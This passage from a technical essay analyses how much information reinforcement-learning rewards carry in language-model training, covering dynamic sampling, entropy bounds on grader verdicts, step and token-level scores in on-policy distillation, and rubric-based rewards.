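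*DAPO* deals with unanimous groups by *dynamic sampling*. The system keeps generating groups and discarding the unanimous ones until the batch is full. When the developers added this rule after all their other changes, the system's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 42 to 50. The gain may partly depend on those earlier changes.

The rule needs more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating up to 3 to 9 times as many per batch. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that sampling one problem until it has both a pass and a fail takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and about 100 at 0.01. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training down, because a few very long responses usually take up most of the generation time. But discarding unanimous groups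 raises the information per update, not per generated response, so an estimate of efficiency has to include the discarded responses.

Some methods try to avoid generating uninformative responses. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) skips problems that are likely to be uninformative before the model attempts them. It becomes more likely to skip a problem with each consecutive pass through the training problems in which all attempts at it earn the same reward, but it always leaves a small chance of trying the problem again. According to Infini-AI-Lab's page for the paper, this matched dynamic sampling with up to 3.35 times fewer responses. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) starts with a few attempts at every problem and gives further attempts to those with the most varied rewards. It reached the target accuracy in maths with up to 2.3 times fewer responses.

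It is less clear how much mixed groups improve the final model. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses problems on which the model's results were mixed. This greatly reduced the number of unanimous groups and sped up early progress, but accuracy levelled off at the same point as in the ordinary run. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after about step 75. It suggests this is because the rule may remove all the correct responses to a problem, but that doesn't fit *DAPO*'s version, which keeps or discards whole groups and never keeps one without a correct response.

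*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a more plausible account. It derives the factors by which dynamic sampling multiplies the expected advantages of correct and incorrect responses. On hard problems, the factor for correct responses stays close to 1 while the factor for incorrect ones becomes very large, so the model mostly learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes hard problems likely to be discarded, and gives these problems more attempts.

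When every verdict in a group is the same, GRPO's zero advantage shows that it did not use the verdicts, but they may still contain information. For example, eight failures with eight different answers rule out eight candidates, yet GRPO makes the same zero update as it does after eight passes. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) argues that such groups can provide meaningful feedback and proposes a way to assign them advantages.

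### At most log₂(M + 1) bits

*sft v rl* proves that the count from the opening example works for any group. Suppose a problem has exactly one correct final answer and the group contains M distinct answers.

1. The grader looks only at the final answer, so responses with the same answer get the same verdict.
2. At most one of the M answers is correct. Either the grader passes every response with that answer and fails the rest, or it fails them all. This leaves M + 1 possible patterns of verdicts.
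3. A variable with M + 1 possible values has an entropy of at most log₂(M + 1) bits, so the verdicts cannot carry more than that about the correct answer.
4. By the data processing inequality, neither can an update that the algorithm computes from the responses and verdicts.

Thinking Machines' estimate of 320,000 bits for 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each changes a good deal under this bound:

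| Assumption | Bits per problem | Bits for 10,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per attempt | 32 | 320,000 |
| 32 distinct answers | 5.04 | 50,400 |
| 5 distinct answers | 2.58 | 25,850 |
| 2 distinct answers | 1.58 | 15,850 |

Even if the model never repeats an answer, the total is less than a sixth of the original estimate. Thinking Machines also count 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each and 16 attempts per question. If every question had a single correct answer, the limit would be log₂ 17 bits for each group of 16 attempts, or 1.36 million bits in total. Both original figures were meant to show that a small set of trainable weights can hold the information, and lower totals strengthen that argument.

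The bound can be far above the actual information, because it is exact only if the learner considers all M + 1 possibilities equally likely. For example, if the correct answer is equally likely to be any of 1,000 symbols and the group contains five of them, all five are probably wrong. The verdicts then carry 0.06 bits, compared with a bound of 2.58.

Real groups contain few distinct answers. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found an average of 2.9 in groups of eight attempts by a model trained with GRPO on maths problems. This puts the bound at just under 2 bits per group, or a quarter of a bit per attempt. Groups averaged 2.3 distinct answers on questions the model had solved and 4.8 on unsolved ones. The bound was therefore highest on questions where every response failed, and GRPO makes no reward-driven update from those groups.

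The bound holds only if there is one correct answer. If the grader might accept any combination of the M answers, there are 2^M possible patterns and the limit is M bits. If it might accept up to two out of five answers, there are 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 patterns and the limit is 4 bits. Any subset of 32 different proofs of a theorem could be valid, so in principle their verdicts could carry 32 bits. The same is true of programs, except that two programs that behave identically on every test get the same verdict, so M should count distinct behaviours under the tests rather than distinct texts.

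A model may produce only one kind of solution even when a task allows many. *EliteReplay* (2026) studies database query writing, where several strategies can be correct, and finds that with standard methods, nearly all the correct samples often use a single strategy. On questions with two valid readings, 128 samples from a GRPO-trained model included correct queries for both readings only 4.2 per cent of the time. The best existing method designed to preserve diversity reached 14.2 per cent.

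The bound for a single correct answer still holds when grading has random errors, because the extra patterns of verdicts are only noise. Random errors make repeated answers useful, since a second verdict on the same answer can help correct a mistake in the first. This works only if the errors are independent, so it doesn't help with a rule-based checker that misreads the same fraction every time.

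### Later epochs and similar problems

When a problem comes up again in a later epoch, M should count all the distinct answers the model has given so far. Once the grader has passed an answer, the correct answer is known, and later verdicts add no information about it. Song and colleagues found that their starting model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even with many samples. On a typical question, the verdicts could therefore carry at most about 5.7 bits about the answer, however many attempts the model made.

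Training on the same problems again can nevertheless be nearly as good as training on new ones. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying how often each problem appeared. Repeating problems up to 25 times did not significantly worsen results on test problems, but repeating them 100 times led to overfitting. With five distinct answers per group, 25 new problems could provide up to 65 bits about their answers, while 25 passes over one problem could provide at most about 5.7 bits.

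A lack of new information about individual answers did not limit those runs. One possible reason is that the weights retained only part of the available information on the first pass, so the model could still learn from another pass over the same problem. Another is that the model improved by learning methods that apply to many problems, in which case the choice of problems matters less.

Feedback on different problems also overlaps when the problems share a method. Suppose a model is equally unsure between two rules for a minus sign in front of a bracket, and its answer to each of 100 equations depends only on which rule it uses. The first verdict shows which rule is right and makes the other 99 predictable, so all 100 verdicts together carry 1 bit. In practice, problems overlap only partly, and a list of the problems doesn't show how much. Tan and colleagues' models improved on maths problems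 from outside the training set but gained little on code and science questions, which suggests that the maths problems had more in common with each other than with the other subjects.

Song and colleagues found another connection between problems. As training concentrated the model on its correct answers to solved questions, its answers to questions it had never solved also became less varied, even though those questions produced no reward-driven update. Eventually, the model in training had solved fewer of the training questions than the original model did with the same number of samples.

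As responses become more alike, M falls, and so does the information in each group, which can shrink towards zero even if the number of attempts per problem stays the same. In *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a policy trained on two puzzle tasks eventually became no more likely to succeed in 16 attempts than in one. Its responses were almost identical, and further training did not help.

### Estimating repetition from training logs

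A log for this purpose needs to include the problem, epoch, final answer and reward for every attempt. A useful measure is the share of problems whose rewards vary within the group, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines as the fraction that can produce non-zero advantages.

Pass rates estimated from small groups of attempts are unreliable. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.08 yields no passes in eight attempts about half the time, and a naive estimate of its pass rate would then be zero. Combining attempts from neighbouring epochs helps if the policy has changed little. *Shrinking The Variance* combines each problem's average with the average across problems, which makes the estimates more accurate when each problem has few attempts.

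The simplest way to estimate entropy is to put the observed frequencies into the formula. This *plug-in* estimate is too low on average, a bias that *Measuring Grammatical Diversity from Small Corpora* (2024) traces to a 1955 paper by Miller. For a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of eight, the plug-in estimate averages 0.37 bits, while the true entropy is 0.47. At a pass rate of 0.01, it averages 0.04 instead of 0.08. Averaging pass rates over problems before applying the formula makes the estimate too high.

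The standard correction, Miller–Madow, adds (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where n is the number of samples and K is the number of different results among them. For eight verdicts that include both a pass and a fail, this adds 0.09 bits. It adds nothing when all eight agree, because K is then 1, so the average at a pass rate of 0.1 rises only to 0.42 bits.

An estimate for final answers must also account for answers the model could give but hasn't yet. *SENECA* (2026) describes the classic Good–Turing method, which estimates the total probability of these unseen answers as the number of answers that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of samples. When every answer appears only once, the estimate is 1, and we learn little more than that the sample is too small.

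Suppose eight attempts at one problem give the answers 24, 24, 24, 24, 18, 18, 30 and 6, and the correct answer is 18. The pass rate is 0.25 and there are four distinct answers. The plug-in entropy of the answers is 1.75 bits, and the Miller–Madow correction raises it to 2.02 bits. Two answers appeared only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of unseen answers is 2/8, or 0.25.

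To estimate the information in the verdicts, we need the learner's probability that each answer is correct. If the model is well calibrated, we can estimate that probability from the share of attempts that give the answer. We have to reduce the observed shares by a quarter to allow for unseen answers, which gives 0.375 for 24, 0.1875 for 18, and 0.094 each for 30 and 6. The remaining 0.25 is the probability that all eight attempts are wrong. The entropy of these five possibilities is 2.12 bits.

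| Way of counting | Bits for the group |
|---|---|
| 1 bit per attempt | 8 |
| Entropy at a pass rate of 0.25, times eight | 6.5 |
| log₂(M + 1) with four distinct answers | 2.32 |
| Estimated probabilities of the five possibilities | 2.12 |

The 6.5 bits mostly measure which answers the model sampled, which the learner can see before any grading. The 2.12 bits depend on the model's calibration, which we can test using the log. Across many problems, answers that make up about half of a group should be correct about half the time. If the model is overconfident, its probabilities need to be adjusted.

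In the next epoch, the model gives 18 five times, 24 twice and 12 once. The grader has already accepted 18, so all eight verdicts are predictable and add no information about the answer. But the factor in Bay and Yearick's formula rises from 0.43 in the first epoch to 0.48. The size of an update is therefore a poor measure of how much new information the verdicts contain.

A forecaster that predicts each verdict from earlier results can measure the overlap across a whole run. Its inputs might include the problem's past pass rate, earlier verdicts on the same answer, and results on similar problems. It goes through the log in order and assigns probabilities to each verdict before the result is revealed. Its score is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual result. On average, this score cannot be lower than the verdict's entropy given the same inputs, so a weak forecaster overstates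 the new information. Suppose the estimate from pass rates alone is 0.6 bits per verdict, and the forecaster averages 0.2 bits on epochs not used to fit it. Then at least 0.4 of the 0.6 bits were already available from the responses and the earlier log.

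## Scores for each step or token

A grader can provide more information about an attempt by scoring each of its steps. If the scores are F₁ to Fₙ, the chain rule splits their information about the target into one term per step:

I(F₁, …, Fₙ; T | A, K) = Σ I(Fᵢ; T | F₁, …, Fᵢ₋₁, A, K).

T is again the target, A the attempt, and K the policy and training history. Each score adds only the information about the target that the attempt and the earlier scores don't already provide. A score with L possible values adds at most log₂ L bits, so n pass-or-fail scores carry at most n bits, compared with at most 1 bit for a single pass-or-fail verdict on the whole attempt. Predictable scores carry much less than these limits.

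### Ten steps with one error

The ten-step solution from the opening section has a sign error in step 4, which gives −2x − 10 instead of −2x + 10. Steps 5 to 10 follow correctly from that result. Ten pass-or-fail scores would carry 10 bits only if each step were equally likely to be right or wrong, regardless of the other steps. If the model gets each step wrong 5 per cent of the time, again regardless of the other steps, each score has an entropy of 0.29 bits and all ten carry 2.86 bits.

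Some graders mark only the first error. Their label has 11 possible values, one for each step and one for "no error", so it carries at most log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. Assume that all 11 are equally likely and that the final answer is correct exactly when every step is. The pass or fail at the end then provides 0.44 of the 3.46 bits. After a fail, any of the ten steps could contain the first error, and the step scores narrow this down in order:

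| Score | Possible positions before | Possible positions after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 correct | 10 | 9 | 0.15 |
| Step 2 correct | 9 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Step 3 correct | 8 | 7 | 0.19 |
| Step 4 wrong | 7 | 1 | 2.81 |
| Steps 5 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which is what a bare fail leaves open. Most of it comes from a single score.

If each step has a 5 per cent chance of error, the 11 values are no longer equally likely. The first-error label then carries 2.30 bits, including the 0.97 bits that the final verdict alone would provide. Marking the first error therefore adds 1.33 bits to the verdict, while scoring all ten steps separately adds 1.89 bits.

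Whether separate step scores carry more information than a first-error label depends on how the grader defines a correct step. If the grader checks each line against the one before, steps 5 to 10 pass, which shows that the model made no second mistake after the error in step 4. If the grader checks each line against the original equation, all six steps fail because of that error, so the ten scores carry no more information than the first-error label.

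The position of the first error carries less information if the learner can already partly predict it. If the learner gives step 4 a 60 per cent chance of being the first error and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine steps, the position carries 2.24 bits after a fail instead of 3.32. The position also doesn't show what the correct line would be.

### Graded scores and noise

Moving from a two-point to a five-point scale raises the most information a score can carry from 1 bit to 2.32 bits. But if the grader cannot reliably distinguish a 3 from a 4, the extra levels mostly record noise.

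Some automatic graders score a step by having a model finish the solution from that step several times and taking the share of correct final answers. Eight completions allow nine possible scores, so the score can carry at most 3.17 bits. Suppose a good step leads to a correct answer 75 per cent of the time and a bad one 25 per cent, and both kinds are equally common. The score then has an entropy of 3.07 bits, but it carries only 0.77 bits about whether the step is good. The other 2.3 bits reflect chance variation in how many completions succeed. A single completion would carry 0.19 bits about the step, so eight provide about four times as much information.

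### Where step scores come from

A person who checks each step can add information that an outcome reward doesn't contain. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected step-by-step labels for maths solutions and trained a verifier to predict them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8 per cent. The verifier was used to judge candidate solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how much faster a policy would learn from step scores.

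Completing the solution many times from each step replaces human labels with computed ones. The best-known version is Math-Shepherd (2024). *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the same idea and trains its verifier on the percentage of completions judged correct, whereas human labels would be 0 or 1. Each completion produces a new outcome verdict, so this method adds evidence. Eight completions from each of ten steps require 80 more verdicts, so a fair comparison would give the outcome-only learner 80 more attempts.

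Such a score measures how likely the completing model is to succeed from that point, not exactly whether the step is correct. If the model often corrects the wrong sign, step 4 gets a high score despite the error. If it doesn't, the score might be 0.75 for each of the first three steps and 0.25 for each of the other seven. Those seven low scores all reflect the same error. Subtracting the previous step's score from each score gives −0.5 at step 4 and 0 at every other step after the first.

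In reinforcement learning, a step's *Q-value* is the probability of success after that step, and its *advantage* is how much the step changes that probability. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that maximising the total advantage also maximises the original reward. Maximising the total Q-value can produce a worse policy.

A two-step problem shows the difference between adding up Q-values and adding up advantages. Suppose a model begins with a substitution half the time and an expansion the other half. After the substitution, it has two equally likely second steps, one that always leads to the correct answer and one that never does. After the expansion, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time whatever it does next. The best policy is the substitution followed by the right second step, which always succeeds. But the Q-values for that route add up to 0.5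 + 1 = 1.5, while those for the expansion add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so a learner that maximises this total would pick the expansion. The model's chance of success at the start is 0.7, so the advantages add up to −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 for the substitution route and 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 for the expansion, which ranks the two routes correctly.

A third source of step scores is a model trained only on outcomes. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a scorer to predict, at every step, whether the final answer will be correct. If its estimate falls by more than a set proportion from one step to the next, the method labels the later step as the first error. For example, if the scorer was trained on many attempts in which −2x − 10 led to a fail and −2x + 10 to a pass, its estimate might drop from 0.7 to 0.1, or by 86 per cent, when −2x − 10 appears at step 4.

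By the data processing inequality, the scorer's labels contain no more information about correctness than the attempts and verdicts it learned from, plus anything its pretraining contributed. The labels can still help. A policy gradient with outcome rewards makes all ten steps of the failed attempt less likely, including the nine sound ones, while the scorer can concentrate the penalty on step 4. This increases the usable information, as described in the opening section, without adding mutual information.

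### When outcomes are nearly as good

Theorists have asked how many more attempts a learner needs if it gets only the outcome reward instead of a score for each step. The answer depends largely on whether different attempts share steps. Suppose the reward for an attempt is the sum of hidden rewards for its two steps. Steps a and b together earn 0.7, a and c earn 0.4, and d and b earn 0.5. The first two attempts show that c is worth 0.3 less than b. The learner can therefore predict that d and c will earn 0.2 together, without having tried that pair or seen a step score.

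Learning is possible even when the outcome is only a pass or fail. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the probability of a pass is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the attempt's features. Their algorithm's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as attempts accumulate. The bound on this shortfall has more factors than in the standard setting, for episode length, the number of states and a quantity κ. κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is an attempt's pass probability. This expression is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 when p is 0.01, so the bound gets worse where a verdict carries few bits.

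Jia and colleagues study a learner with a fixed set of n attempts and their total rewards. It fits step rewards whose sums match those totals, and then trains as if it had observed them. If the reward function is one of |R| candidates and each attempt has H steps, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √(C · log|R| / n).

Here log|R| is, up to the choice of units, the number of bits needed to identify the reward function. C measures how well the data cover the new policy, as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the old policy did. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step supervision, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

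C compares single steps rather than whole attempts, which is the important part of the proof. Suppose the old policy uses a fair coin to choose between two actions at each of ten steps, the state doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the new policy always makes the same sequence of ten choices. Each of those choices becomes twice as frequent, so C is 2. The complete sequence becomes 1,024 times as frequent, so a bound based on whole sequences would require 512 times as many attempts.

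This advantage largely disappears for language models. A language model's state is all the text so far, so two responses that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level measure of coverage is essentially the same as the one for whole sequences. Many differently worded solutions do share the same mathematical step, but the theorem does not establish how much a network benefits from that.

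The pass rate is still a rough guide. A policy that reproduces only the current model's correct solutions makes each of them 1/p times as likely, where p is the pass rate. That ratio is 2 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.001. Outcome rewards should therefore come closer to step rewards on problems the model already solves fairly often. This assumes a version of the theorem for cautious learners that requires coverage only of the best policy. The basic version requires coverage of every policy the learner might end up with.

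*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) considers a learner that collects its own attempts. Its first result resembles the one for fixed data. Outcome rewards require only about H times as many attempts as step rewards if one distribution of states and actions could cover every policy reasonably well and the learner's model class is suitable.

Their second result, by contrast, shows that step rewards can greatly reduce the number of attempts a learner needs. They construct two-step problems in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers and the learner knows exactly how actions lead to states. With step rewards, a learner can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of attempts that grows as d², whereas the number grows exponentially in d with outcomes alone. The outcome-only problem is as hard as a known type of search problem in which almost every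 action earns the same reward, and only actions close to an unknown direction earn a different one. The learner can predict almost every outcome in advance, so the outcomes carry almost no information, however precisely the grader measures them.

The two results are compatible because they assume different things. The first assumes good coverage and allows almost any form of reward. The second assumes a simple form of reward, which is enough when the learner sees each step's reward but not when it sees only the sum. The problems that are hard when the learner sees only the sum must therefore fall outside the conditions of the first result.

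| Setting | What the result assumes | Cost of seeing only outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data (Jia and colleagues) | Rewards add up over steps, and the data cover each state and action | Polynomial in the number of steps |
| New attempts, good coverage (Chen and colleagues) | One distribution covers all policies, and the model class is suitable | About a factor of H |
| New attempts, simple reward (Chen and colleagues) | The reward depends on d numbers, with no limit on coverage | Exponential in d |

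Chen and colleagues also identify a risk in learning step scores from outcomes and then optimising a policy against them. If the scores are slightly wrong, the policy may keep producing attempts that don't reveal the mistake, and in the worst case no number of further attempts will reveal it. Their algorithm avoids this by updating its estimates of the step rewards and its plan together.

### Step rewards in training

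In *Learning to Think*, Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) compare step and outcome rewards for language models. They keep the reward for the final answer and also reward each segment of the model's reasoning for how much it raises the estimated probability of a correct answer, with a penalty for excessive changes to the parameters. They report about 3.7 per cent better performance than GRPO with outcome rewards alone, and twice the accuracy per token. The gain over other step-reward methods was about 2 per cent.

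Their preliminary experiment suggests why scoring segments might help. They stopped two small reasoning models after each of up to 30 segments and asked for an answer. Accuracy peaked at around 16 to 20 segments and then declined, and on average the models used more than twice as many tokens as they needed. An outcome reward gives the same credit to useful and unnecessary segments of a successful attempt.

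But the new reward also favours short reasoning, so the comparison changes both the training goal and the number of scores. To isolate the effect of finer feedback, an experiment would need to give both learners the same evidence and vary only which steps it applies to. Finer rewards also don't always help. In a low-rank training experiment by Gernitis, the run with step rewards collapsed.

### A teacher that scores every token

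In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes a response and a teacher model scores every token. Fu, Huang and colleagues say that developers have used this method or a close variant for models including Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes the procedure:

1. The student writes a response, and the system records the probability that the student gave to each token.
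2. The teacher processes the response in a single pass, which gives the probability that it would have assigned to each of those tokens in the same context.
3. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A policy gradient uses that number as the token's advantage. It takes no account of the token's effect on later rewards.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the reward in base 2 is −3.3. If both gave it 0.9, the reward is 0. Averaged over the student's responses, the penalties equal the *reverse KL divergence*, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. This divergence is also expressed in bits, but it measures disagreement, so a reward of −3.3 does not mean that the learner has received 3.3 bits of information. If the teacher gives the same token the same penalty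 every time, the learner can predict the penalty and gets no new information from it.

Thinking Machines Lab claims that reinforcement learning teaches O(1) bits per episode and distillation teaches O(N), where N is the number of tokens in the response. This describes how the maximum information grows with response length and is not a measurement. The two methods also have different targets, because token scores carry information about how the teacher writes, while an outcome reward carries information about which answers pass.

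To measure the effect on training, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base. The student matched the teacher's score on the AIME 2024 competition in under 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The lab puts the speed-up at 7 to 10 times in training steps and 50 to 100 times in computation.

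Only the first of those figures comes from needing fewer steps. The rest comes from using less compute per step, with shorter responses and smaller batches. Reinforcement learning needed nearly full-length responses so that the model could learn the length limit, whereas a teacher can score an unfinished response. The lab says smaller batches were possible because the additional bits per episode make the gradient less noisy. But small batches worked well only because the student could already produce the kind of text that the teacher favoured. In another of the lab's experiments, where the student could not yet do this, distillation needed much larger batches.

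The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train the teacher. Anyone without a suitable teacher would have to do the whole reinforcement learning run before distilling. The lab interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, while distillation copies a strategy that has already been found. If information is counted in proportion to length, feedback on each token of a 1,000-token response carries a thousand times as much as a single verdict, yet the number of training steps fell by at most a factor of ten.

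Starting from the same kind of model, the Qwen team reached 67.6 per cent on AIME 2024 with reinforcement learning, using 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4 per cent with on-policy distillation, using 1,800. This comparison is less controlled because the teacher could also provide knowledge that the reinforcement learning run never had access to.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 responses per step, and the student approximately matched the teacher's performance on AIME. Verdicts would soon have stopped adding information about that problem's answer. The teacher's scores can still carry new information, because each response leads to contexts in which the student has not yet seen the teacher's preferences.

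A better teacher doesn't necessarily provide more information, though. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher has capabilities that are new to the student. In one of its tests, teachers from the same model family with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were indistinguishable to the student.

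### Why most token scores carry little

Most tokens in a response are easy to predict, and the teacher usually gives them high probability, as the student does. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 4 billion. They found that 29.2 per cent of the token scores were exactly zero and 51.7 per cent were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. These near-zero scores were concentrated among tokens to which the student had given high probability, so the student's probabilities largely predict them.

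*TIP* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens by how uncertain the student is and how much it disagrees with the teacher. The student was confident and the teacher agreed on 40 to 47 per cent of tokens. Training on half of the tokens, chosen by uncertainty, generally matched or beat training on all of them. Tokens on which the student was confident but the teacher disagreed were also useful, though they made up only 3 to 15 per cent of the total. Training on fewer than 10 per cent of all tokens, taken from this group, did nearly as well as training on all tokens. The scores in this group are large, and they are also surprising because the student was confident.

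But a large score can be predictable. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) reports that some tokens keep a large gap between student and teacher even after training has levelled off. A gap that has stayed the same for many steps adds almost no information. Large scores can also reflect style. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a blog post, discusses a variant in which the teacher is the same model with access to a reference solution. In that variant, words such as "wait" and "alright" could have larger gaps than mathematical terms.

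Scores are less reliable where the teacher is uncertain. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) finds that the method's learning signals are unstable in these cases and that the student's most likely tokens keep changing. After distillation, 6.8 per cent of the student's tokens had high entropy, compared with 18.5 per cent of the teacher's, so the student had not picked up much of the teacher's uncertainty.

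The scores may also carry little information about correctness. Ding and Zhang checked whether the teacher's score for the final answer had the right sign, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. The 4-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to 20.4 per cent of the correct answers and positive scores to 40.8 per cent of the wrong ones. By the formula for grader errors, the sign carries 0.12 bits about whether the answer is correct. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave negative scores to about 97 per cent of both the correct and the wrong answers, so the sign of its score carries only about 0.001 bits.

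Those figures apply only to the final answer, where this method is least likely to catch an error. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong answer, because the answer is predictable from the text before it. A low count for the answer tokens therefore doesn't rule out useful information earlier in the response.

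Ding and Zhang's training experiments are harder to dismiss. Training only on responses where the teacher's sign was wrong worked about as well as training only on the others. They then restricted training to the 20 per cent of tokens that the student had found least likely, and gave each the same score of −0.5, which carries no information because it never varies. The student improved about as much as with the teacher's scores. A constant score of +0.2, by contrast, made the model collapse. Another version used no teacher and gave larger penalties where the student was more uncertain. It reached 50.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 35.1 per cent for ordinary distillation.

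In this setting, most of the gain did not depend on what the teacher knew. The student's thinking mode was off, and its responses grew to about 12,000 tokens during training, so the penalties may have brought back a way of reasoning it had already learned. A student that needed new knowledge from its teacher might respond differently. The blog post reports a small result that points the same way. On a task where models had to fix bugs with minimal edits, students of two very different teachers ended up almost identical, and one rewrote far less of the code than its teacher did.

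An estimate of the information in token scores should begin with how predictable they are. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and we sort each score into negligible, positive or negative. With three possible values per token, the scores carry at most 1,585 bits. If 52 per cent of the scores are negligible and we can tell which ones from the student's confidence, 480 tokens remain. If 80 per cent of those scores are negative and nothing else helps to predict them, each carries 0.72 bits, or about 350 bits in total. Overlap between the remaining scores would reduce this further.

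Finer categories would raise the figure again. A score stored as a 16-bit number could carry up to 16 bits, but most of those bits would encode the exact value of the teacher's probability, which hardly matters for deciding which token is better. Anyone who quotes a figure for bits per token therefore has to state how finely they divided the scores.

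## Rubric scores

A rubric lists separate qualities a good response should have, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the response on each one. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way on medical and science questions:

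1. A stronger language model reads the question and a reference answer and writes a rubric for that question, with 7.5 criteria on average.
2. The policy writes 16 responses.
3. A judge model decides which criteria each response meets.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ. Here cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.
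5. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

One of the medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric criteria include the formula, the calculation of the full deficit as 780 units, a recommended first dose of about 150 units, and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit at first.

In another version, which did best overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single rating from 1 to 10. A policy trained this way on questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent when the judge had no rubric. Both judges used a ten-point scale, so neither reward could carry more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and this ceiling cannot explain the difference. The judge's ratings depended on what it had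 read, and giving it the reference answer without a rubric raised the score from 23.9 to 31.7 per cent.

### What a single reward keeps

Ten independent criteria, each met half the time, carry 10 bits per response. Most systems then combine the marks into one number. *RubricArmor* (2026), for example, uses the plain fraction of criteria met. That fraction has 11 possible values, and the middle ones are much more common than the extremes, so its entropy is only 2.7 bits. A pass threshold discards more:

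| What the algorithm keeps | Bits per response |
|---|---|
| Ten separate marks | 10 |
| Number of criteria met | 2.7 |
| Whether the response meets at least six | 0.96 |
| Whether it meets at least eight | 0.31 |
| Whether it meets all ten | 0.01 |

Unequal weights can preserve more of the pattern of marks. When each criterion is marked separately, Gunjal and colleagues' formula gives an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and an avoided pitfall 0.9. A rubric with two essential, three important and two optional criteria and one pitfall is close to their average mix. If its eight marks are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, their unweighted sum carries 2.5 bits and their weighted sum 4.9. With weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every pattern would have its own total, so the sum would keep all 8 bits.

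A policy gradient can't use most of that extra information, because the total only scales the update for the whole response. A total of 1.7 instead of 1.6 makes the update slightly larger, without showing which criteria the response met. The entropy of a weighted reward can therefore greatly overstate the usable information. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the HealthBench score was 38.8 per cent without the importance labels and 37.2 per cent with them.

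Group normalisation also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses. The responses' total rewards can be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, but GRPO assigns the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, in all three cases. The paper's method normalises each reward separately before adding them, so a response that scores higher on both gets an advantage of 1.41. In maths training with one reward for accuracy and one for length, this method achieved up to 6.3 percentage points higher accuracy than GRPO on the AIME competition.

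Separate normalisation recovers less than the paper suggests when all the totals are equal. In its example, two of three responses meet only the first criterion and the other response meets only the second. The normalised scores for the two criteria are then exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero for every response. With three criteria, the sum can differ from zero. If one response meets only A, one meets only B and two meet only C, the responses that met A and B get an advantage of 0.13 and the two that met C get −0.13, because A and B are rarer. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, separately normalised rewards do not depend on the total alone, although each response still ends up with one number.

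### Passing on the separate marks

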